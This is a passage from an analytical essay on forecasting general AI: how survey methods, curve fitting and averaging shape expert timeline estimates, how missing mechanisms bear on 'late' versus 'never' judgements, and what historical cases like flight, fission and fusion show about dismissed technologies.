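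Data cleaning could also change late dates. Some respondents typed a calendar year, such as 2033, where the form asked for a number of years, so Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023 from every answer between 2000 and 3000. This correction is sensible, but it would change an intended answer of 2,500 years to 477.

### How a curve turns doubt into a date

To combine the two forms, the researchers first turned each person's three answers into a complete forecast. They used the gamma curve, which gives the probability of arrival within t years as:

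F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, from x = 0 to x = t/θ

The number k controls the curve's shape, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer chose the k and θ that minimized the sum of the squared errors between the curve and the person's three answers.

F(t) eventually rises to 100% for any values of k and θ. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same curve for their 2019 survey, acknowledge that this, "strictly speaking", misrepresents respondents who think HLMI may never be achieved.

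The effect can be large. Suppose four people all expect full automation in about 10 years if it ever arrives, with the same chance in each year that it has not yet come. They differ only in p, the probability that it will ever arrive. If each answers a fixed-years question accurately, the gamma curves that fit their answers best give these results:

| p | Answers for 10, 20 and 50 years | When the person's own probability reaches 50% | When the gamma curve reaches 50% |
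|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 75%, 97% | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 30%, 45%, 58% | 26 years | about 30 years |
| 0.4 | 20%, 30%, 39% | never | about 100 years |
| 0.3 | 15%, 22%, 29% | never | about 210 years |

The last person thinks full automation will probably never happen but will come soon if it does. The curve passes within about two percentage points of all three of this person's answers, yet it describes someone who is sure full automation will come but expects it to take two centuries.

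All four people have the same conditional timeline, but a researcher who compared these curves with their answers about "never" would find that the doubters gave much later dates. This connection would look like good evidence that a distant date expresses doubt, even though the analysis created it.

The form that asks for years can have the opposite effect. If the same four people set their doubts aside when naming a year, they all enter 10 years for a 50% chance, and nobody can tell the doubters from the believer. So the results could show the person with a p of 0.3 giving a date 10 years away or 210 years away, depending on which form they got.

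Arrival dates are even harder to estimate for people who answer 0% throughout. In 2023, at least 15% of those who estimated probabilities for full automation gave it no chance within 50 years. Any curve that stays near zero for 50 years and rises afterwards fits such answers almost perfectly, whether it rises in 2200 or in the year 200,000. The fitting procedure still produces one of these curves, but the respondent's answers don't determine which.

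This makes the headline date for full automation less reliable than the one for HLMI. The combined forecast of 2116 is 93 years after the survey, but half of the respondents gave answers only for the next 50 years, so their forecasts beyond that come from the curve. The HLMI date of 2047 falls within the 40 years that people were asked about.

Readers can easily mistake an extrapolation for an opinion. Adamczewski summarised his combined results for tasks and occupations by saying that at least a quarter of experts gave full automation by 2103 a chance that rounds to 100%. This figure is an extrapolation, and he says that none of the experts had answered a question about 2103. In a discussion of the report, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a commenter treated the figure as the experts' own view and said that they did not seem to be "really experts".

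### Changing the curve

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a person's answers but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases it matched two and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years of the survey, but the curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

He blamed part of this on squared errors, which treat a change from 90% to 95% the same as one from 50% to 55%. He therefore tried a measure that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried other standard curves, and "flexible" ones he designed to pass exactly through all three answers.

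None of this changed the group's forecast much, probably because the gamma curve fitted most people fairly well. That is reassuring about the curve's shape within the years people were asked about, but not about its treatment of "never", because all of these curves assign all of a person's probability to future dates. A fairer test would use a curve that can level off below 100%, such as the p × G(t) that medical statisticians use for patients who may be cured.

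### Combining the forecasts

How researchers average the curves matters much more. The original analysis took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski preferred the median, and also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, since he regarded them as two ways of asking the same thing. The results for 2023 were:

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
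| Tasks (HLMI), gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL), gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His reconstruction of the original method gave 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The 80% date for occupations is 2843 because opinion was so divided. At 2080 and 2100, many people's curves were close to 0% and many others were close to 100%, with fewer in between. The large group near zero keeps the mean down for centuries. The median does not depend on how low that group's probabilities are, and it rises as soon as more than half of the curves do.

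The choice between mean and median therefore determines whether a minority's doubts show up. If six experts in ten are certain that a technology will arrive within 50 years and the other four are certain that it never will, the mean levels off at 60%, but the median reaches 100%, as if no expert had any doubt. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether it is taken over probabilities or years. He was much surer that researchers should publish the range of answers. In his pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave full automation between a 1% and a 60% chance by 2048.

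Statisticians sometimes recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, and it falls only to 5.05% if the second expert says 0.1% instead. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the group's forecast 0%, however many others disagree, and if someone else says 100%, the forecast is undefined. Many respondents gave such answers, so Adamczewski could not use the method without first replacing them with less extreme numbers. An analyst who does that has to decide whether 0% means "impossible" or only "very unlikely", and the respondents were never asked which they meant.

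Most readers see none of this because they are shown only a single date from the survey. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a forecast for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both. The summary of the 2022 survey reposted in Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) acknowledged that its headline figure of 37 years "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation.

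### Zhang and colleagues' "57% shorter"

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues also found a large effect of question form. People asked to name years gave timelines for human-level machine intelligence 57% shorter than people asked to name probabilities. In the survey's fullest model, question form was the only factor that significantly predicted a person's date, apart from having studied in Asia in one version of the analysis. Factors such as workplace, citations and familiarity with AI safety were not significant predictors.

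The true difference is somewhat smaller. The 57% comes from a statistical model of the logarithm of each person's timeline, in which the form that asks for years had a coefficient of −0.57. Since e^(−0.57) is also about 0.57, timelines given on that form were about 57% as long as the others, or about 43% shorter. In the 2016 survey the coefficient was −0.34, so timelines on that form were about 29% shorter.

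Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing the result to mention that it would not survive a standard correction for testing many factors at once. The effect is probably real, since three AI Impacts surveys found one in the same direction, but its size is uncertain. Part of the effect may come from the gamma curve. People who gave probabilities did not give a year for a 50% chance, so the researchers had to read one off the curve, which makes partial doubters look like people who expect a very long wait.

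### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Professional forecasters might be expected to handle these questions better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to persuade each other. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares what they said about advanced AI in answer to different questions. The superforecasters' medians were:

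| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will a single AI system pass four specified tests? | 2060 |
| How likely is Nick Bostrom to affirm that AGI exists by 2050? | 20.5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% |
| How likely is AGI by 2070? (asked in a survey after the tournament) | 13% |

A date of 2060 and a 13% chance by 2070 seem to contradict each other. The date came from a question asking when and the probability from one asking how likely, and the forecasts differ in the direction we would expect from that change in form. But the two questions also defined the technology very differently. The date was for passing four tests: a long conversation with judges trying to unmask the machine, questions from many fields, programming problems, and learning an old video game. The survey's AGI had to be a cheap and complete substitute for human labour, or transform the economy just as deeply. A forecaster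 could reasonably expect a machine to pass the four tests decades before the survey's AGI arrived, so the comparison can't show how much the wording mattered.

Other answers in the survey make a better test because the subject stayed the same. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly account for these gaps. Many people seem to agree that something will happen but give it less than an even chance when asked for a probability.

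The superforecasters also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability shouldn't be lower. Seventy-eight superforecasters answered each question, and if they were the same people, some must have contradicted themselves. Evidently, even skilled forecasters with months of practice can give inconsistent answers about distant events, at least in a survey that offered no reward for accuracy.

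### Questions that would keep the judgements apart

A better survey would ask about possibility, arrival and timing one after another, so that nobody has to express one judgement through another. For general AI, the questions might be:

1. How likely is it that such a machine is possible, meaning that neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out?
2. How likely is it that anyone will ever build one, at any date and for any reason?
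3. Suppose that someone does build one eventually. How likely is it that the first will exist within 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 years?

Anyone who answers 0% to the second question should skip the third. Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 questions, these have no cut-off at 2100, so people who are certain the technology will arrive, but only after that date, would not appear to doubt that it will. The third question uses fixed years because that format did slightly better in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, and it includes distant years so that researchers have less to extrapolate.

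The survey should ask half of the respondents when the technology will arrive before asking how likely it is ever to arrive. If people form the two judgements separately, the order should make little difference. If thinking about a long wait makes them doubt that the technology will ever exist, the group asked about dates first should give lower probabilities of arrival, or at least different ones.

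The survey should also include a milestone that almost nobody doubts is possible, such as a machine that can do one ordinary job. Researchers could ask about it in both forms, as AI Impacts did with the retail salesperson, to see how much the form alone changes the dates. If the dates change more for general AI, the extra change is more likely to come from doubt that general AI is possible.

Surveys should show respondents what their answers imply before they finish. Someone who gives a 30% chance that general AI will ever arrive and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will arrive within 10 years would see that this implies a 15% chance within 10 years overall, and could then revise either number. Researchers would keep the two answers separate in the analysis, so the results would show that this respondent expects general AI soon if at all, rather than in two centuries.

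## What a missing mechanism shows

People who doubt general AI often point out that nobody knows how to build it. Some conclude that it is a long way off, and others that it will never exist. Whether either conclusion follows depends partly on why general AI doesn't exist yet.

### Barriers, unbuilt designs and unknown methods

Sometimes people know of a barrier, a reason why the technology cannot work. For example, the laws of thermodynamics forbid perpetual motion machines. A barrier lowers p, the probability that the technology ever arrives, but it is no reason to predict a later arrival date. Someone who is 90% sure that physics forbids faster-than-light ships should set p to at most 10%, but that belief gives them no reason to predict the year 3000 rather than 2500.

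Sometimes people know a method that nobody has carried out yet, as with Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2 before the Science Museum built one from his plans. A sound design is good evidence that the technology is possible. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether anyone will pay for it, and a forecaster can use the plans to estimate how long it will take to build.

Most researchers don't think there is a proven barrier to general AI, although Landgrebe and Smith believe they have found one. But nobody has a complete design that experts agree would work. This missing mechanism could be evidence for a late date, for "never", or for both.

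One common opinion is that a missing mechanism mainly moves the date. To test this, suppose a forecaster starts by giving a technology a 10% chance of being impossible, a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and a 70% chance of arriving later. The forecaster then learns that nobody knows how to make it. This news is certain if the technology is impossible. How likely it is otherwise depends on how hard people have looked:

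- If few people have looked, they would probably lack a method anyway. The chance of this might be 95% for a technology that is more than ten years away and 60% for one that is nearer.
- If many people have looked hard for a long time, they would probably have found a method for anything possible. The chance that they still lack one might be 30% for the more distant technology and 10% for the nearer one.

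Bayes' theorem then gives these results:

| | Before the news | After the news, if few have looked | After the news, if many have looked hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 10% | 11% | 30% |
| Within ten years | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| Later | 70% | 75% | 64% |

When people have searched only briefly for a mechanism, failing to find one changes the expected arrival date more than the probability that the technology is possible. The common opinion that a missing mechanism mainly affects the date is wrong after a thorough search, because failing to find one then triples the chance that the technology is impossible.

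Researchers have searched for a way to build general AI for seventy years, but for most of that time they lacked the computing power to try the methods they use now. The human brain also shows that general intelligence is possible. Someone who therefore starts with only a 1% chance that general AI is impossible ends up at about 4%, even if they assume the search was thorough. Their probability that it will arrive within ten years falls from 20% to about 7%.

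### Several missing parts

A technology can also lack several parts at once. Suppose that researchers have to find the missing ideas one after another, that each takes five years on average, and that each has a separate 5% chance of being impossible to find:

| Missing ideas | Conditional median | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 years | 95% |
| 2 | 8 years | 90% |
| 4 | 18 years | 81% |
| 8 | 38 years | 66% |

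Every missing idea delays the technology, but p falls only because each idea brings a new doubt. For general AI, the ideas may share much of the same doubt. A machine that can do what a brain does can learn, plan and remember, because brains do all of these. Someone with a single 5% doubt about whether machines can match brains would keep p at 95% in every row, and each row would keep its date. A list of missing abilities is therefore better evidence for a late date than for "never", unless there is a particular reason to think one of them is beyond any machine.

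### Why a technology can seem decades away until the end

Some people doubt that a missing mechanism is even good evidence for a late date. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that a technology feels far off to anyone who doesn't know how to make it, whether it is fifty years away or two. He points to pioneers of flight and nuclear fission who misjudged their own work shortly before it succeeded.

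He gives several reasons why the feeling is a poor guide:

- The date depends on the people who know most. An average researcher may have no idea how to do something that the leading team is about to do.
- Tools improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years. Researchers who find their work painfully difficult may be judging the future by this year's tools.
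- To know that general AI is decades away, someone would have to know which parts are missing and how hard they are to find. Yudkowsky thinks that people are unlikely to understand this until they have nearly finished.

Yudkowsky also suspects that many experts who call general AI distant have no model of future progress. At one conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that it was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. They named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50% to 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

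The essay's title comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no such signal for general AI.

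### Objections to Yudkowsky's argument

A reader who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did replied that an absence of signs is still weak evidence. In the example with the three possibilities, if researchers lack a method just as often when a technology is less than ten years away as when it is further off, the chance of arrival within ten years stays at about 20% after a brief search. If they lack one only 60% of the time when it is that close, the chance falls to 14%. Yudkowsky says that Enrico Fermi knew how to build the first fission reactor three months beforehand, which suggests that insiders do eventually see how to do the work. So if the leading teams have no idea how to build general AI, it probably won't arrive within a few months, but outsiders may not know what those teams know.

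Yudkowsky's historical examples are also selective. People remember a famous scientist who was wrong about an invention that soon arrived, and forget the many who correctly said that something was decades away. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. To find out how informative such statements are, someone would have to count both the correct and the mistaken ones.

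Another reader compared the wait to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before each roll, including the last, the right expectation is twenty more rolls, so someone can reason well and still be wrong about the timing right up to the end. The same argument might defend AI forecasters. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* notes that their predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever they are asked. If the chance of success were 4% every year, "25 years on average" would be the correct answer every year until general AI arrived.

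The argument also doesn't help decide between "late" and "never". People who don't know how to do something have the same feeling whether or not it is possible. Yudkowsky's examples all turned out to be possible, so they can't show how often the feeling is right.

His prediction that there would be no alarm has held up better. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once expected to show that general AI was imminent, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have now done all of these, but none led to broad agreement that general AI was near. In 2026 experts disagree about whether it has already arrived.

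### Children who call unlikely things impossible

Psychologists have found that young children make a mistake like the one Yudkowsky describes, but about possibility instead of timing. Shtulman and Carey (2007), in *Improbable or impossible?*, asked 48 children aged 4 to 8 and 16 adults whether extraordinary events could happen in real life. The children, like the adults, said that impossible events such as walking through a wall could not happen, but they often said the same about events that were merely improbable, such as keeping a lion as a pet. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (2025) summarises the pattern by age. Four-year-olds rejected the improbable events nearly as often as the impossible ones, and six-year-olds rejected them about half the time. Even eight-year-olds accepted them less often than adults did.

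Shtulman and Carey concluded that young children try to imagine how an event could happen and, if nothing comes to mind, take this as evidence that it can't. An engineer who says "I can't think of a way to build it, so it must be impossible" would be reasoning the same way.

Later experiments have made this explanation less certain. Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), in *Denying the possible*, review many of them and confirm the basic finding, including among children in China and Iran. But thinking of a way an event could happen does not seem to be enough to convince a child that it is possible. In one study, 6- and 7-year-olds explained how strange events could happen, for example by saying that someone could get a peacock from a pet shop. Most of them still said the events could not happen, although they may have been explaining how the events would happen in a story.

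Precedents worked better. Children were more likely to accept that a pet zebra was possible after hearing about a pet elephant. Hearing how a juicer makes pickle juice made them more willing to believe in cauliflower juice, but hearing how it makes apple juice did not. A precedent with an explanation convinced them more than a precedent alone.

These findings are about children, and the adults in the original study readily accepted that improbable events were possible. Adults did not start calling improbable events impossible even when researchers made them answer quickly. So there is little direct evidence that experts make the children's mistake. But if adults also rely on precedents, successes in AI could change their opinions about what is possible even when they do not understand how the systems work. A mathematician who has seen a machine settle one open problem has a reason to expect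 it to settle others, even without knowing how it did so.

Goulding and colleagues also describe two results in which distance made children less doubtful. Children aged 5 to 7 were more willing to accept unusual events in faraway places than in their own country. Children aged 5 to 8 thought events were more possible in the future than in the past, mainly when the events were truly impossible, such as becoming invisible.

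### Explaining an outcome and then expecting it

Adults seem to change their estimates of how likely something is after explaining how it could happen. In 1991 the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed research on this in "Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment". In one experiment, people imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than the others did. Koehler suggested that people temporarily assume an outcome is true to explain it, and that this makes the alternatives harder to think of afterwards.

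This doesn't contradict the findings about children. Everybody already knew that either candidate could win, so imagining a victory changed how likely it seemed, not whether it seemed possible. Together, the findings suggest that a detailed story about how researchers will build general AI could make a believer too confident of an early date, but might not sway someone who thinks general AI is impossible. A detailed list of obstacles could have the opposite effect on the believer.

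Even naming the parts of an outcome can raise its estimated probability. In a 1994 study by Koehler and Amos Tversky, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. Other students estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

### Adding routes and multiplying steps

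Arithmetic can have an even larger effect. Suppose an optimist lists separate routes to general AI, any of which would be enough, and gives each a 20% chance. A pessimist lists steps that must all succeed and gives each an 80% chance. If the items on each list are independent:

| Number of items | At least one route works | Every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% |

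If an optimist lists five independent routes to a technology, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If a pessimist lists five independent steps that must all succeed, each with an 80% chance, the chance of success is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Both can reach almost any answer by making the list longer.

In practice the items are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research turns out to be easy, and each of the pessimist's five steps has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and 35% if it is hard. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all five succeed is 58%, not the 33% that independence would give. The same correction lowers the optimist's result. If there is a 25% chance that research is easy, and each of the five routes has a 65% chance of working if it is easy and 5% if it is hard, the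 average is still 20%, but the chance that at least one route works falls from 67% to 42%.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* applies the pessimist's method to AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It multiplies the chances of a series of steps in software, hardware and society to get about 0.4%. In the online discussion, readers raised the "multiple-stage fallacy", the mistake of making an outcome look improbable by dividing it into many uncertain stages. The writers replied that they had allowed for connections between the steps. For example, their 46% chance that manufacturers would produce enough chips and power assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and they said it would be much lower without that assumption.

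This answers the complaint about independence, but a list of steps can also leave out alternatives. The writers thought that success by 2043 depended on new training methods that would let AI learn faster than people do, and gave these a 40% chance. One critic doubted that such methods were necessary. People learn most physical skills within ten years, so a machine that learned at the same speed could be ready in time. A separate 50% chance of succeeding this way would raise the chance for the step from 40% to 70%, and the overall result from 0.4% to 0.7%. That is still small, but other steps may have alternatives too.

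The result also applies only to 2043. Suppose five steps each have a 50% chance of success by then but a 98% chance eventually. The chance that all five succeed is 3% by 2043 and 90% in the long run. Multiplying the steps' chances of success before a deadline therefore reveals little about whether the technology will ever exist.

### What AI researchers think is missing

Polls of AI researchers sometimes ask about a method and sometimes about the result, and readers can easily confuse the two. At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, far fewer people said "never" about understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought than about machines simulating every aspect of human intelligence. Five people thought that researchers already understood the brain's basic operations well enough. The demanding phrase "every aspect" may explain part of the difference. Many in the audience may also have expected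 researchers to know a method long before anyone carried it out, and others may have thought that understanding the brain would not be enough to build such machines.

In a 2025 survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about a method of reaching AGI, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing AI systems was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people took part, 67% of them from academic institutions.

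The 76% may still have thought AGI likely. A researcher could give existing methods a 20% chance and still be 95% confident that some method will work eventually. For many respondents, the missing mechanism was partly a matter of choosing a different method. More than 60% thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it would work largely with explicit rules and symbols.

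Researchers who trust existing methods also see gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) drew mostly on interviews with experts who thought that continued scaling would be enough. It still concluded that every limitation it examined required further advances before AI could reliably automate most cognitive work. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree about what AI lacks but disagree about whether scaling will provide it.

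### Forecasts of AI's limitations

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which weaknesses of AI would last. It drew up the list from panellists' own written answers to an earlier question, as *Introducing LEAP* explains. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts then predicted what share of the panel's experts would call each weakness a serious limitation of the best AI systems at the end of 2030. The median forecasts were:

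| Limitation | Share expected to call it serious |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 20% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 35% |
| Limited ability to generalise | 50% |
| Acting in the physical world | 50% |
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% |

Metacognition here means knowing what one does and doesn't know, and continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills after training ends. One panellist wrote of these problems, "I don't know how to solve this with RL" (reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success), and added that AI needed fundamental advances. Yudkowsky would accept that the panellist didn't know how to solve them with RL, but would not treat this as good evidence that a solution was far away.

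The experts disagreed widely. For the physical world, half of the forecasts were between 30% and 75%, a tenth were below 20% and another tenth were above 90%. The experts were also predicting their colleagues' opinions, which raises the difficulties that titotal described, and none of them was estimating whether AGI is possible. A weakness that most experts still call serious in 2030 might be gone by 2035.

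The same is true of a question the Forecasting Research Institute asked in April and May 2026 about which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040. An obstacle that only delays AGI until 2041 counts as a block, so someone could list ten blocks and still have a p of 99%.

### Where the missing abilities stand

The clearest change since those forecasts is in original mathematics. In 2025 the panel also estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved only one. The experts' median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some panelists with low forecasts said that AI could not do creative mathematics and would need "entirely new architectures". Others gave different reasons, such as the long wait before the prize committee accepts a proof.

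In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. Either researchers had found the new architecture that the panellists thought this required, or no new architecture was needed. In both cases, the panellists had treated a gap in their knowledge as a reason to expect a long wait, but the proof came in little more than a year.

Models' scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose problems might take a doctoral student several days, also rose faster than the panel expected. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) predicted a score of 75% by 2030, but Todd found that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

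AI systems can also work independently for longer. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. When the panel answered in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. In May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. By December, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though perhaps not 80% of the time.

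Planning in the physical world is a different problem. In *Insights from the Frontier*, Kinas (2026) quotes January interviews in which Yann LeCun called hierarchical planning "completely unsolved". A person planning a trip from New York to Paris first decides to go to the airport, then works out how to get there, without planning each muscle movement in advance. LeCun thinks AI succeeded with language first because language is easier than the physical world, citing the lack of useful household robots as evidence. Success on long software tasks doesn't refute his view. But the institute's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so a machine could meet it without being able to make such a trip.

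The state of continual learning is harder to judge, because no single test settles it the way a proof settles a conjecture. In the same interviews, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AI still lacked it. Developers can give a system memory by storing notes for it to consult later, and LEAP's panellists mostly expected this approach to keep improving. It is less clear that a system with good notes can master a new skill as an employee does over months in a job. People will regard the ability as nearly solved if they think notes are enough, and as missing if they think the model itself has to change.

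Hassabis also said that AI lacked true creativity, by which he meant the ability to come up with an important new question or conjecture, not just answer one. Proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't meet that standard, since Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859.

### How many ideas are missing

Hassabis gave a 50% chance that scaling up existing methods, with some adjustments, would be enough for AGI. If not, he thought AGI might need one or two breakthroughs, and fewer than five. He expected AGI in five to ten years. His timeline therefore depends on a guess about how many ideas are missing and how long each will take.

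Bouchard (2025), in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, looked at similar gaps but made a very different forecast, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. The main argument is that general intelligence requires fast learning. DeepMind's program AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the video game StarCraft II to reach the level of top players. By a deliberately generous estimate, a professional needs at most 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

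Bouchard also thinks more computing power can't make up the difference, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. If the calculation is right, this is a barrier only to that method. Researchers could avoid it by finding a more efficient way to learn, and brains show that one exists.

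Some of Bouchard's evidence is out of date. Bouchard asked why no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field, and six months later OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture. The point about slow learning doesn't depend on this evidence, because a system could learn very inefficiently and still make discoveries.

Bouchard does not doubt that AGI is possible, and writes that people will surely learn how to build it if progress continues for another thousand years. Bouchard is therefore confident about both questions but answers them very differently. These answers are hard to reconcile with a constant yearly chance of success, because a 0.1% chance in seven years would mean only about a 13% chance in a thousand years.

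They are consistent if several ideas are missing. If AGI needs four discoveries, one after another, and each takes twenty years on average, the chance of making all four is about 0.05% within seven years and practically 100% within a thousand. But this requires Bouchard to be almost certain that several discoveries are missing. If there is even a 5% chance that only one is missing, and it also takes twenty years on average, the chance of AGI within seven years is at least 1.5%, which is fifteen times Bouchard's limit.

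## What became of technologies judged distant or impossible

People who argue about general AI often cite experts who dismissed an invention shortly before it arrived. Yudkowsky, for example, cited dismissals of flight and nuclear fission. Some of these experts had made a narrower claim and others had only predicted a date, though popular versions of the stories say they called the invention impossible.

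### Powered flight

In "Is the Airship Coming?" (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901), the leading American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a machine able to carry even one person at will would require a new metal or a new force. In "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" (*The Independent*, 22 October 1903), he asked whether engineers might have to admit that people could never solve the problem of flight. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight eight weeks after the second article appeared.

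Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. In his 1903 article, he also wrote that people would quite likely fly between continents in the twentieth century, once somebody had found the natural forces to make it possible. He accepted that flight was possible in principle, but wrongly doubted that anyone could achieve it with steel, cloth, wire and the engines of his day.

One of his arguments was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives its wings four times the area but makes the machine eight times as heavy, so each square foot of wing must lift twice the weight. The geometry is correct, but lift also increases with the square of the speed, so the larger machine only has to fly about 1.4 times as fast to support the extra weight.

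In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. Orville remembered it differently. In Fred Kelly's authorised 1943 biography of the brothers, Wilbur says on the way home from a disappointing summer of glider tests that people would not fly within a thousand years. Both versions are later recollections. The two forecasts are very far apart, but either could express the same discouragement, which makes them a good example of what the fourth view describes.

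The brothers lacked reliable figures for a wing's lift and a way to control the machine in a turn. They tested small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel that autumn and solved both problems within about a year.

### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Researchers in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei with protons the year before. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used much more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right about that method. In a 2011 article about the remark, John Jenkin argues that Rutherford was less dismissive in private and had advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

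Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of the missing mechanism, a reaction that could keep itself going. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, those two could split two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ nuclei would split, as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing of any element that behaved this way.

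Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938. Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi then called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

Fermi's 10% was his estimate of the chance that a chain reaction was possible. Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons uranium releases, and if there were too few, no amount of time or money would produce a chain reaction. His team started the first reactor on 2 December 1942. The estimate may still have been a good one, since one in ten such possibilities should turn out to be real. Fermi's case shows that someone can think a technology is probably impossible and still have good reason to work on it.

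### Fusion power

Physicists have had little doubt that fusion can release energy, because it powers the Sun and has powered hydrogen bombs since 1952. They lacked a way to confine a gas at over a hundred million degrees for long enough to get more energy out than they put in.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, repeats the old joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. The experts in Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) gave a median date of 1986 for controlled fusion. The 2016 schedule for ITER, a large experimental reactor in France, had its main fusion experiments starting in 2035, and a 2024 revision moved the start to 2039.

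In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, and no power station runs on fusion yet.

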